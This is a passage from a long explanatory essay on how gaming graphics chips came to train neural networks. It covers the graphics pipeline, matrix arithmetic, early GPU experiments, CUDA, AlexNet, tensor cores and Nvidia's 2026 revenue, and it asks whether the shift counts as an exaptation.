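The first people to train neural networks on graphics processors could buy the chips unaltered and write programs for them. The new use appeared in papers and code, which don't generate patents that cite the chip's own patents, so both patent measures would have missed it at the start. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing acknowledge the general problem that many inventions are never patented, because firms often protect only their best ones.

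Patents might follow once companies begin to redesign chips for the new work, but by then the measures would record adaptation and date the change of use too late. The measures would also give different sizes for that change. The US classification that Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing used puts computer graphics and artificial intelligence in separate classes, so a citation between them would count in full. The newer codes that He and colleagues used put image processing and neural networks in neighbouring subclasses of computing. Two patents with one code each would share two of the four levels, for a field distance of 0.5. Even with a content similarity of 0.7, the exaptation value would be 0.35, slightly below the average patent's maximum.

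Crossing a class boundary isn't good evidence of a new function. A part can move to another industry and do the same job there, as the box girder did when it went from ships to the Britannia Bridge. Some boundaries are also meaningless, since Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing note that US classes 424 and 514 are effectively the same class. They repeated their analysis with much broader categories, and their main result on complexity held up. Broader categories help with duplicate classes, but they don't distinguish a new function from an old one in a new place.

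Citations between papers also miss some uses. Ferreira and colleagues expected a 1950 paper on "spin echoes" to be cited more and more in nuclear magnetic resonance, the technique behind MRI scanners. They found no clear sign of this, probably because researchers in that field publish in journals outside the database. Similarly, somebody who trains a neural network on a graphics processor may name the chip when describing their methods but cite nothing about its design.

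The IKEA study comes closest to a method that would have worked for chips, because it relied on what people reported doing with a product they had bought. Researchers could search papers and shared code to find which chips people used and for what. To calculate a rate, they would have to start as the drug study did, with every chip that went on sale in some period, including those that never found a second use.

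## Why can a graphics chip run a neural network?

The features that first made graphics chips suitable for neural networks were already there to draw games. Following one frame from the game's description of a scene to the colours on the screen helps explain them.

### How a graphics processor draws a frame

Games represent objects as meshes of triangles, each defined by its three corners, or vertices. The chip turns the triangles into a picture in a fixed sequence of stages called the graphics pipeline.

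The first stage calculates where each vertex belongs on the screen. A vertex consists of four numbers, (x, y, z, w). The first three give its position, and the fourth, which usually starts as 1, lets a single 4×4 matrix turn, resize and shift an object. For example, the first row of a matrix that shifts a point 10 units to the right is (1, 0, 0, 10). For the point (2, 3, 5, 1), the new x is 1×2 + 0×3 + 0×5 + 10×1 = 12, and the other rows give the new y, z and w in the same way. Each vertex takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions, and the same matrix applies to every vertex of the object.

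The next stage, rasterisation, finds the pixels that each triangle covers. It also blends values between the corners, so a pixel halfway between corners with values of 0 and 100 gets 50. A small program called a pixel shader then computes the colour of each pixel. It might combine the angle of the light with a colour from a texture, an image (of bricks, say) that the game stretches over a surface. Where triangles overlap, the chip usually keeps the pixel nearest the viewer.

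The earlier chips offered only a few built-in operations at each stage. *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2005) describes how manufacturers made the vertex and pixel stages programmable from 1999 onwards, because developers wanted more realistic lighting and surfaces.

Most of a graphics chip's work is computing the colours of pixels. A high-definition screen has over two million pixels, and a game has to redraw most of them at least 30 times a second. Peddie (2017) points out in *How Did We Ever Live without GPUs?* that this is too much for a single processor. If a shader takes 100 operations per pixel, the total is about six billion operations a second. But no pixel's colour depends on another's, so the chip can compute them in any order and many at once.

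An ordinary processor (CPU) suits programs in which each step needs the result of the one before. Its designers try to make each step finish quickly, so they use many of its transistors to predict which instruction comes next and to keep recent data close at hand. Graphics designers can use those transistors for arithmetic. According to a University of Illinois course text, the time a GPU takes on one item hardly matters, because it always has others to work on while that one waits for data. One instruction can also control many arithmetic units, as long as neighbouring pixels need the same steps. If pixels in a group take different branches of a shader, the whole group has to go through both.

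All these units need a steady supply of data, especially from textures, so graphics cards also have fast memory. Owens and colleagues reported that a $417 card could read or write 35 billion bytes a second. Another card, priced at $447, sustained over 63 billion operations a second, while a fast Intel processor of the time had a theoretical peak of about 15 billion.

### What a network layer computes

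To compute each output, a neural network layer first takes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is 0.5×2 − 1×3 = −2. The layer then adds a constant and applies a simple curve or threshold to the result.

For one example, such as one image, the weighted sums amount to multiplying a matrix of weights by a column of inputs. For a batch of examples, the columns stand side by side and form a second matrix:

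Y = WX, where Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ WᵢₖXₖⱼ

Here *W* holds the weights, *X* holds the inputs, and Yᵢⱼ is the *i*th output for the *j*th example. Like the pixels of a frame, the entries of *Y* all require the same steps, and none depends on the result of another. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and consists mainly of more matrix multiplications.

Drawing and neural networks both require a large amount of identical, independent arithmetic. Both also multiply matrices, but drawing's 4×4 matrices don't explain the match. Early programmers mostly ran their calculations on the pixel processors, not on the vertex processors, which used those matrices to move the corner points. Mark Harris of the chip company Nvidia gave two reasons in a 2005 chapter of the handbook *GPU Gems 2*: chips had more pixel processors (16 against 6 on the leading cards),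 and the pixel processors' results went almost directly into memory.

Many networks for images use convolution, in which a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and produces one weighted sum at each position. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (Krizhevsky, 2009) reports that convolution took 90% of the training time in a network that sorted small colour pictures into ten classes.

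Programmers can rearrange a convolution into a matrix multiplication. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a small example that applies two filters, each covering 2×2 pixels, to an image of 3×3 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Each filter has 12 weights and fits on the image in four positions.

1. Write the weights of each filter as a row, which gives a 2×12 matrix.
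2. Copy the 12 image values under the filter at each position into a column, which gives a 12×4 matrix.
3. Multiply the two. The 2×4 result contains both filters' sums at all four positions.

The disadvantage is that the rearrangement duplicates values. The image has 27 values but the second matrix has 48, because the patches overlap and the centre pixel belongs to all four. With an 11×11 filter, a value may appear 121 times. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* had already used this rearrangement for both the forward and the backward pass. Chetlur and colleagues added a library of routines that makes the copies piece by piece in the small, fast memory on the chip, so the full matrix never takes up space in the card's main memory.

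### Operations per byte

A thousand arithmetic units are of little use if data reaches them too slowly to keep them busy. Harris therefore recommended graphics processors for calculations with high "arithmetic intensity", the number of operations divided by the number of data words moved. Dividing by bytes instead makes it easier to compare a calculation with a chip's specifications.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. If the layer uses 32-bit (four-byte) numbers, the weights occupy 67 MB. For every example, the chip does one multiplication and one addition with each weight, so a batch of 128 examples needs 2 × 128 × 4,096 × 4,096 operations, or about 4.3 billion. The inputs and outputs add about 2 MB each, so the chip moves about 71 MB in total and does 60 operations per byte. For a single example, it still has to read all the weights but does only two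 operations with each, or 0.5 operations per byte.

The GeForce GTX 580, a gaming card that Nvidia released in November 2010 for $499 according to TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580*, illustrates this difference. Its 512 arithmetic units can each do a multiplication and an addition 1.544 billion times a second, for a maximum of 1.58 trillion operations a second. TechPowerUp lists the same figure and a memory bandwidth of 192.4 billion bytes a second, so the card can do about 8.2 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory.

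| | 1 example | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 34 million | 4.3 billion |
| Data moved | 67 MB | 71 MB |
| Operations per byte | 0.5 | 60 |
| Time for the arithmetic, at peak speed | 0.02 ms | 2.7 ms |
| Time to move the data, at full bandwidth | 0.35 ms | 0.37 ms |

The chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the layer takes. With one example, fetching data is slower, and the arithmetic units run at about 6% of their capacity. A batch of 128 examples is 128 times as much work but takes only about eight times as long, because the card reads each weight once and uses it 128 times. For this layer, arithmetic becomes the limit when the batch reaches about 17 examples.

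These are best-case figures because they assume each number crosses between the memory and the chip only once. The card's largest on-chip store holds 768 KB, far less than the weights take up, so a real program multiplies the matrices in small blocks and reads some numbers repeatedly. It fetches the next blocks while it computes on the current ones. Even with these techniques, Chetlur and colleagues' convolution routines reached only 23% to 51% of peak speed on two later Nvidia cards.

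The ratio also explains why neural networks suited these chips better than many other machine learning methods did. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) rejected several other methods, including decision trees and nearest neighbours (which classifies a new example by finding the most similar old ones), because those methods needed too much memory access.

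Their own network did not take full advantage of the ratio. It adjusted its weights after every image, so it had to read them again for the next one, as in the first column of the table. That may be partly why it ran well below the chips' advertised speeds. Steinkraus and colleagues themselves blamed the manufacturers for not publishing how the chips' caches worked.

### Disguising matrices as pictures

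Before manufacturers provided a language for general calculations, programmers could reach the arithmetic units only by giving the chip something to draw. They stored their numbers as textures, wrote the calculation as a shader and read the resulting colours as numbers. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used this texture method for a network that finds text in images. Each layer worked as follows:

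1. The program stores the weights in one texture and a batch of inputs in another.
2. It draws a rectangle with one pixel for each entry of the result.
3. It labels the rectangle's corners with positions in the two textures. The rasteriser blends these labels across the rectangle, as it would to spread bricks over a wall, so the pixel in row *i* and column *j* receives the addresses of row *i* of the weights and column *j* of the inputs.
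4. A shader multiplies that row by that column, adds up the products and writes the sum as the pixel's colour.
5. The program draws a second rectangle, whose shader adds the constants and applies the curve. It saves the picture as a texture, which becomes the input to the next layer.

The method worked on unaltered cards, but it made simple operations awkward. A shader could contain only a limited number of instructions and texture reads, so a long sum might need several rounds of drawing. One standard technique adds the numbers in pairs, halving their count each round, so summing 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds. Packing four numbers into each pixel, in place of its red, green, blue and opacity values, saved time, but some operations then needed a mask to pick out one of the four. Steinkraus and colleagues wrote roughly 20 shaders to train a network with only two layers.

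Moving data to the card could take longer than the calculation. In Oh and Jung's test, creating the textures took 88% of the graphics processor's time, and the matrix multiplication took less than 6%. Steinkraus and colleagues' computers could send data to the card at a billion bytes a second but read results back much more slowly. They kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent images in groups of 1,000. Each input number sent to the card led to about three multiplications and additions per unit in the network's middle layer, and they estimated that the layer needed at least 300 units to make the transfer worthwhile.

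### What the chips lacked

A pixel shader could read from anywhere in a texture but write only to its own pixel. This works for drawing, where each shader computes one colour for one known place, and for the forward pass of a layer, where every output has a fixed position. It is a serious obstacle for programs that decide during the calculation where to put a result, as many sorting methods do. Programmers could often rewrite such a calculation so that each destination collected its own data, or use the vertex stage, which could move points and so choose where to write results.

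Precision mattered more for neural networks than for graphics. Graphics processors originally produced colours with 8 bits per channel, which allows 256 levels each of red, green and blue. In 2002, manufacturers introduced floating-point numbers to the pixel stage. These can represent both very large and very small values, but manufacturers did not agree on a format. By 2005, Nvidia's cards offered 32 bits, while those of its competitor ATI used 24.

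Steinkraus and colleagues found that the missing 8 bits harmed training. Their network made about twice as many errors reading handwritten digits after training on the ATI card as after training on a CPU. Training on the Nvidia card worked as well as training on the CPU. An already trained network gave the same results on the ATI card as on the CPU, so the problem lay in adjusting the weights.

Training makes many tiny changes to a network's weights, and a number format with too few bits can round them away. In ATI's format, the next number after 1 is about 1.000015. If a weight is 1 and an adjustment would add 0.000005, the result rounds back to 1. A thousand such adjustments should raise the weight to 1.005, but it stays at 1. With 32 bits, the gap after 1 is about 0.00000012, so each adjustment changes the weight.

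Other gaps in the chips' arithmetic hurt scientists more than they hurt people training neural networks. Owens and colleagues complained that the chips had no whole-number arithmetic, which cryptography needs, and no 64-bit floating-point numbers, which large simulations often need. Steinkraus and colleagues matched the CPU's accuracy without either feature.

Gaming cards have also often lacked error correction, which detects and repairs bits that flip by accident in memory. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 Full Specs* lists the card as having none. A flipped bit in a game may give one pixel the wrong colour for a thirtieth of a second, but a flipped bit in a stored weight affects every later calculation that uses that weight. If the bit is one that sets the number's scale, the flip can make the weight enormous.

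Everyone who wanted to calculate rather than draw lacked a suitable language. Programmers could write shaders in C-like languages, but these still required them to work with triangles and textures. Debugging tools were so poor that many people checked their calculations by displaying intermediate values as colours on the screen. Brook, a language researchers had built on top of the graphics system, hid some of the graphics details by translating ordinary-looking array operations into shaders and textures.

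Owens and colleagues were too pessimistic when they described the difficulty as inherent in graphics hardware and warned scientists not to expect 64-bit arithmetic and a familiar programming language within "a generation or two." In 2006, Nvidia introduced CUDA, which let people program its chips in a version of C without drawing anything, and the GTX 580 did 64-bit arithmetic at an eighth of its 32-bit speed. *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (Peddie, 2025) lists later additions aimed more directly at neural networks, including faster memory and units that multiply small matrices in hardware. Manufacturers also brought back 16-bit numbers to speed up training, this time with methods of adding up results that preserve accuracy.

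## How did graphics chips come to train neural networks?

One of the first neural networks on graphics hardware ran on a professional workstation, before gaming cards were up to the job. In 1998, C. A. Bohn used a machine from Silicon Graphics (SGI) to train a self-organising map, a network that arranges examples by similarity. The map is a grid of units, each holding a short list of numbers. For every example, the program finds the unit whose numbers come closest, then moves that unit and its neighbours part of the way towards the example:

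new value = (1 − *a*) × old value + *a* × example

If *a* is 0.1 and the example is 200, a unit at 100 moves to 110. Graphics hardware does the same calculation when it lays a 10% opaque image over another. SGI's workstations had fast built-in functions for blending images and for finding the smallest value in an image, and Bohn's method used both. *Implementing Neural Networks on GPU Hardware* (Gauntt, 2010) lists Bohn's method as running at 0.8 to 5.3 times the speed of an ordinary processor, so in the worst case the graphics hardware was slower.

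The method didn't work well on home computers. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Self-Organizing Maps Computing on Graphic Process Unit*, tried it on PC graphics cards and found that Nvidia's cards lacked one of the functions Bohn had used and ATI's lacked another. Their program had to copy intermediate results to main memory so that the computer's main processor could perform the missing function. It took 4,000 milliseconds, compared with 120 on the main processor alone. Gauntt explains that card makers had largely given up speed in 2D functions to gain speed in 3D. At this stage, the demand for better 3D graphics was making the hardware less suitable for Bohn's network.

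Larsen and McAllister (2001) used a more general technique in *Fast matrix multiplies using graphics hardware*. They multiplied large matrices on cheap graphics hardware by having it draw the calculation as a picture. The chips' limited precision ruled out most real uses, and they offered the method as "a technique ready for technology on the horizon". Manufacturers were already making the chips programmable for game developers, and they added support for floating-point numbers in 2002. That year Thompson, Hahn and Oskin (2002), in *Using Modern Graphics Architectures for General-Purpose Computing*, tested the new chips on matrix multiplication and on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions.

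Programmable chips also sped up large self-organising maps. Luo and colleagues rewrote their program as shaders, and on a map of 512 × 512 units an ATI card took 511 milliseconds and an Nvidia card 900, compared with 2,000 for a Pentium 4 processor. On a map of 128 × 128 units, the processor beat the ATI card. The programming also mattered, since their first version took 2,889 milliseconds on the Nvidia card for the large map, longer than the processor, before they cut the time to 900 by using fewer rounds of drawing. One piece of shader code found the correct minimum on the ATI card but a wrong one on the Nvidia card.

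### The first networks on gaming cards

Two groups began running the more common layered networks on gaming cards at almost the same time. One was at Microsoft, where a patent application by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, dates back to a filing of 9 December 2003. A journal received the other group's paper, by Oh and Jung, four weeks later. The new use therefore entered the patent record early, although through a software company. A measure based on citations would capture it only if the application cited patents from another field.

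Oh and Jung used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro only to run a network that had already been trained to find text in images. For each pixel, the network examined points in the surrounding 11 × 11 square and decided whether the pixel belonged to a letter. The CPU's time was 11.743 and the card's was 0.530 (they give no units), a ratio of about 22, which they rounded to 20. The ratio would be about 190 without the time spent creating textures. They didn't name the CPU or describe the code that ran on it, so the result doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the graphics chip.

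Steinkraus and colleagues did train a network to read handwritten digits, and they compared speeds more carefully. They timed a 3 GHz Pentium 4 once with their own code and once with a math library that Intel had tuned for its processors. The table gives training speeds as multiples of the speed of their own code on the Pentium.

| Units in the middle layer | Pentium 4 with Intel's library | Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra | Card's speed relative to the library |
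|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 600 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The paper's summary mentions a speed-up of more than three times, but the card was at most 1.5 times as fast as the tuned library, and it was slower on the smallest network. An ATI card ran the largest network seven times as fast as the researchers' own processor code, but its 24-bit numbers made the training too inaccurate to use.

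The chips' small on-chip memories are part of the explanation. Matrix multiplication reuses each number many times, so it should have suited these chips. *Understanding the Efficiency of GPU Algorithms for Matrix-Matrix Multiplication* (2004) reports that even nearly optimal programs were surprisingly inefficient. The chips of the time couldn't fetch stored numbers quickly enough to take advantage of the reuse.

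Steinkraus and colleagues had reasons to keep using graphics cards that had little to do with the 1.5-fold speedup. Training a handwriting recogniser took one to three weeks per language, and special hardware for machine learning had a bad record. One of them had taken part in or watched several failed attempts with analogue chips, FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can rewire) and parallel computers. These machines were expensive, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. A good gaming card cost $200 to $500, and sales to gamers would fund faster successors that could run the same program. The latest generation of cards had already doubled the program's speed.

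They also expected manufacturers to make the chips more general, because the manufacturers had a "great incentive" to do so. That was a fairly good forecast for 2005, although it concerned the chips themselves and not their eventual use for neural networks.

Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard extended the work to convolutional networks in 2006, in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. Rearranging convolutions into matrix multiplications and using a tuned library made an ordinary processor 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as it was with straightforward code. The graphics processor was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the same baseline, so once again most of the gain was available from better programming of the ordinary processor.

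### From Brook to CUDA

Ian Buck, one of the Microsoft paper's three authors, led the development of the Brook language as a doctoral student at Stanford University. He and his colleagues presented it in 2004 as a system for general-purpose computation. Their test programs included basic matrix operations, image segmentation and ray tracing, but no neural network.

Brook made it easier to try out ideas, but programs written in it ran somewhat slower. Gauntt describes a master's thesis by Davis, who used Brook for several kinds of network. Two of them ran about twice as fast on the graphics card as on a processor with a tuned library. A third ran far more slowly on the card because Brook didn't support the kind of memory updates it needed.

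By the time the Microsoft paper appeared, Buck had moved to Nvidia, where he helped create CUDA, the company's version of C for programming its chips. Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006 and released it the following year. Nvidia had also changed its chips to support CUDA.

Nvidia intended CUDA mainly for scientists and engineers. According to The Next Platform, a trade publication on large-scale computing, researchers' early success in moving parts of their simulations to graphics chips compelled Nvidia to create it. Peddie lists climate models, fluid dynamics, cryptography and finance among the programs that people moved to the chips after CUDA appeared. Games remained the main reason to improve the chips, and Nvidia saw a much larger opportunity in AI than in scientific computing only after 2012.

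By 2006, when The Next Platform starts its story, researchers had already been multiplying matrices on graphics hardware for five years. The story also leaves out that Buck had trained a neural network on a gaming card before he helped design CUDA. This use was therefore known inside Nvidia, even though the company was aiming for a different market.

CUDA made larger experiments practical. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. They reported speeds up to 70 times that of a dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million adjustable numbers took about a day instead of several weeks.

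Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used the extra speed to revive a 1980s method of adjusting a network's weights. In 2010, they used a graphics card to train a large network of plain, fully connected layers on handwritten digits, with a constant supply of slightly distorted copies of the training images. The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits (0.35%), the best result at the time. The following year, the group's convolutional networks won a contest to recognise German traffic signs, with fewer errors than the human volunteers made.

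### Were the chips really 100 times faster?

By 2009, people were reporting that graphics chips ran neural networks 100 or more times faster than CPUs. Victor Lee and colleagues at Intel challenged such figures in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010). They tuned 14 calculations suited to parallel hardware for both an Nvidia GTX 280 graphics chip and an Intel Core i7-960 CPU. On average, the graphics chip was only 2.5 times faster.

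Intel sells processors, so it had an interest in reporting a small speedup. Still, its figure is close to what people without that interest had found when they used a tuned library on the processor. The speedup was 1.5 times for Steinkraus and colleagues' largest network and about 2 for Davis's. The larger speedups tend to come from comparisons with a weak or unknown baseline. Gauntt cites a network that supposedly ran 200 times faster on a graphics card, but warns that its creators published no processor code and didn't say whether they had optimised it.

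*Neural Network processing on the GPU*, a lecture from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, explains how a figure like this arises. The lecturer timed only the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that many networks apply to each weighted sum, and found the graphics card 200 times faster than the processor. He noted that the test was unfair because the processor was old and the compiler had produced slow code for it. The card also computed the exponential in the formula with a dedicated circuit, while the processor needed a long software routine. A real network spends most of its time on weighted sums, where the card has no such shortcut.

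These objections don't make the early timings false. A team whose own processor code took weeks did save that time when the graphics card finished in a day. But the speedup ratio depends on how much effort programmers put into each version of the code, as well as on the hardware. Raina's team compared its card with a dual-core processor, while Intel's test used a newer four-core chip. That difference explains some of the gap between the 70-fold and 2.5-fold speedups, though probably not most of it.

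The 2.5 figure does not fit every neural network either, because it averages 14 different calculations, while training consists mostly of matrix multiplication and convolution. It also leaves out the time programmers need to tune code and the ease of adding a second card to a desktop computer. For well-written code in 2010, a single-digit advantage is the safest estimate.

### AlexNet

A lower error rate, not a speed-up, convinced most researchers. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group began to assemble in 2007. From 2010, its organisers ran an annual contest to name the main object in each picture. Contestants had about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture and made an error if none was right.

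Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a convolutional network now called AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Peddie's *The history of AI cuts through visual computing* says the margin shocked everyone watching.

AlexNet had 60 million weights and trained on two GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each. One card couldn't hold the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half the filters on each and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

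The winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures. A single network, with an error rate of about 18%, would still have won easily. The contest entry therefore took much more computing than two cards running for six days, but was still within reach of a university group.

Whether AlexNet needed graphics chips at all depends partly on how much faster they were, which is disputed. If one card did the work of 2.5 well-programmed processors, two processors would have taken about two weeks to train the network, which is inconvenient but possible. If one card did the work of 70, they would have taken about a year, and nobody would have tried the dozens of variants that such a project requires. The true ratio for this network was probably nearer to 2.5. Even so, a group that can test an idea every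 week will learn faster than one that has to wait two or three weeks.

Datasets had grown along with computing power. Sutskever later told Communications of the ACM that the general-purpose graphics processor had been "a key enabler" of neural networks' success, since the core ideas were old. In the same article, Bryan Catanzaro, then at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave equal weight to richer datasets. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected that faster chips and bigger datasets alone would improve their results. A network of this size would have learned little useful from the few thousand labelled pictures in many older collections, however fast the hardware.

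In 2012, a Google project trained a network with a billion connections without using graphics chips. It used 10 million images from YouTube videos and about 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores, and one of the network's units came to respond to cats. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Adam Coates, Catanzaro, Ng and colleagues reported training a network of similar size in a couple of days on three commercial off-the-shelf ("COTS") machines fitted with graphics processors. With 16 machines, they could train a network with more than 11 billion weights.

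This comparison is better evidence about cost and convenience than about chip speed, because Google's system was designed for general use in its data centres and much of its work went into communication. It still showed other laboratories that they could work at Google's scale without a budget as large as Google's.

### Chips and software for neural networks

Until 2014, researchers wrote most of their neural network code themselves, using tools Nvidia had made for games and scientific computing. That year, Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of routines and its first tool made specifically for neural networks. Chetlur and colleagues, most of whom worked at Nvidia, argued that deep learning needed a shared library, like those scientists had long used for matrix arithmetic, so that each group would not have to retune its own code for every new chip. Adding cuDNN to Caffe, a popular program for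 building neural networks, made it 36% faster on a standard model.

The arithmetic units themselves changed in 2017, when Nvidia introduced tensor cores in a generation of chips called Volta. Nvidia described them as designed specifically for deep learning. A tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third. This takes 64 multiplications and additions, which an ordinary arithmetic unit would do one after another. A large matrix multiplication breaks down into many of these small ones. The inputs are 16-bit numbers, and the running totals can use 32 bits.

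Peddie's description of the whole history, "Nobody planned the sequence," fits the steps up to AlexNet, when each group was solving its own problem. It doesn't fit cuDNN and tensor cores, which Nvidia deliberately made for a use it could already see. In the vocabulary of exaptation, these two are secondary adaptations.

Nvidia later put tensor cores into its gaming cards, where they fill in missing pixels, generate extra frames and remove noise from images with realistic lighting. Games do these things by running neural networks, so the tensor cores are still used for the job Nvidia designed them for, and their move into gaming was not a second change of use.

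### Data-centre chips in late 2026

Data-centre chips and gaming chips now share their basic arithmetic design but differ in much of their other hardware. Peddie notes that designers of the data-centre versions prioritise memory capacity, fast connections between chips and the ability to divide one chip among several users. Gaming cards still have display outputs, circuits that compress video for streaming and units that trace rays of light.

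Nvidia's data-centre chips retain some ability to render graphics. Nvidia's 2022 technical description of the H100 states that the chip is not meant for graphics and that only two of its processing clusters can run vertex and pixel shaders. The main version has 66 clusters, so in principle it could still render a game with about 3% of them.

Nvidia's product has also changed. AlexNet's creators could put two cards into a desktop computer. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack that links 72 graphics processors with their own memory, networking and ordinary processors. It brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* in Tom's Hardware.

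On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported results for the three months to 25 October. These results don't allow an exact comparison of gaming and data centres, because Nvidia stopped publishing a separate gaming figure earlier in the year. It now includes gaming in "Edge Computing", along with workstation graphics, car chips and robotics (PCGamesN, *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs*). Our World in Data (2026) checked eight quarters that Nvidia had reported both ways and found that Edge Computing equals the sum of all the old categories outside data centres. For the same quarter a year earlier, Nvidia published a data-centre figure, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion* gives the gaming figure.

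| Revenue, in billions of dollars | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 51.2 | 107.6 |
| Everything else | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Gaming alone | 4.3 | Not published |
| Total | 57.0 | 115.8 |

Data centres brought in 13 times as much revenue as everything else combined, so gaming made up at most 7% of the total. If its share of that other revenue was the same as a year earlier, gaming brought in about $6 billion, or 5% of the total.

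The data-centre figure includes networking equipment and chips for scientific computing, so it doesn't show how much Nvidia earns from training neural networks. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, also notes that the company doesn't separate training from inference, which is running networks that are already trained. Revenue outside data centres rose by 42% over the year, compared with 110% for data centres, so gaming's small share doesn't mean that the gaming business is shrinking.

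## Was the move from graphics to deep learning an exaptation or a predictable fit?

The answer depends on the generation of graphics chip, because the three-part test gives a different result for each. People have run neural networks on the programmable gaming chips of 2002 to 2005, the chips Nvidia sold with CUDA from 2006, and the chips with tensor cores it introduced in 2017.

| Hardware | Shaped for an earlier use? | Neural networks not a design aim? | Useful for them before a redesign? | Result |
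|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming chips, 2002–2005 | Yes | Yes, on present evidence | Yes, but barely | Exaptation |
| Chips with CUDA, from 2006 | Yes | Yes, but general computing was an aim | Yes | Deliberate opening to unspecified uses |
| Tensor cores, from 2017 | No | No | No | Adaptation |

Game developers' wishes shaped the first generation. Ian Buck, who later led CUDA, recalls in Nvidia's *Inside the Programming Evolution of GPU Computing* that around 2000 the demand for realism drove much of the development. Developers wanted to run a program at every pixel, and these programs had only four to eight instructions. Buck said this long after neural networks had succeeded, but his account agrees with what Owens and colleagues wrote in 2005. Neural networks then ran on unaltered graphics cards, though one maker's cards were too imprecise to train them well and the other's were hardly faster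 than a CPU running well-written code.

The second generation is harder to classify. On 8 November 2006, Nvidia launched its GeForce 8800 chips with two announcements. One promoted them as the basis of "the premier gaming platform", and the other introduced CUDA for "computation-intensive applications". The Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) reported that hardcore gamers would be the first target market. But the chips also had features for computing, including a small shared memory that let the processor cores exchange intermediate results. That memory was an adaptation for general computing, whereas the arithmetic units served both games and calculations. In 2007, Nvidia's chief scientist, David Kirk, told the graphics hardware website Beyond3D that he wanted to enlarge the part of the chip that both uses shared.

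Whether the move counts as exaptation depends on how broadly the new use is described. It counts if the use is training neural networks, which Nvidia had not designed these chips for, but not if the use is parallel arithmetic other than drawing, which it had. Both descriptions are accurate. Nvidia opened its chips to a whole class of calculations and left customers to find out which ones were worth doing, so "exaptation" understates the company's role and "adaptation" overstates it.

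Tensor cores are the easy case, since Nvidia designed them for neural networks from the start.

Calling the early chips an exaptation doesn't settle whether their new use was predictable. The test for exaptation is what the designers intended, and an outsider might have noticed a good match that the designers had ignored.

### What Nvidia's people expected

Statements made before AlexNet's victory in 2012 are the best evidence of foresight, because the path looks obvious in hindsight. Most of Nvidia's early statements were about science and industry. The CUDA announcement listed product design, data analysis, technical computing and game physics. Three months later, Nvidia (2007) called its chips "ideally suited" to seismic processing, bioscience and financial modelling. Andy Keane, who managed the computing business, told Beyond3D that Tesla, a new product line only for calculation, was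 mainly for customers in fields such as oil and gas and finance. In April 2008, Kirk expected video encoding and Photoshop plug-ins to speed the shift to parallel computing, according to bit-tech's *Nvidia's David Kirk on CUDA, CPUs and GPUs*.

Nvidia also promoted a project by Evolved Machines, a Palo Alto company that simulated neural circuits on graphics chips. Nvidia's customer story *Evolved Machines* (2007) says the simulations ran about 130 times faster than on ordinary processors, and it predicts advances in image detection and robotics. In a talk covered by CRN's *Nvidia's Top Brain Talks Future of Graphics Computing* (around 2008), Kirk praised the work as a way to learn how to model smell and visual recognition. When someone asked whether it might lead to "A.I. overlords", he laughed and declined to answer.

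Evolved Machines was trying to reverse-engineer the brain, so this was not a forecast of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. According to Desktop Engineering's *NVIDIA's Tesla Borrows from Games to Advance High-Performance Computing* (2008), the company wanted to understand biological circuits first and then build machines on the same principles. AlexNet came from a different line of research, which adjusts the weights of a much simpler network to reduce its errors.

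Buck came closer to anticipating the move to deep learning. According to his online CV, *Ian Andrew Buck*, he spent the summer of 2003 at Microsoft Research working on graphics-chip versions of handwriting and speech recognition. In Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview*, from about 2009, he remembered thinking at Stanford that vastly more computing power in a PC would be a "game-changer" for fields including computer vision and AI. He also expected consumers to benefit from faster vision, speech and handwriting recognition, and to search their photos by face.

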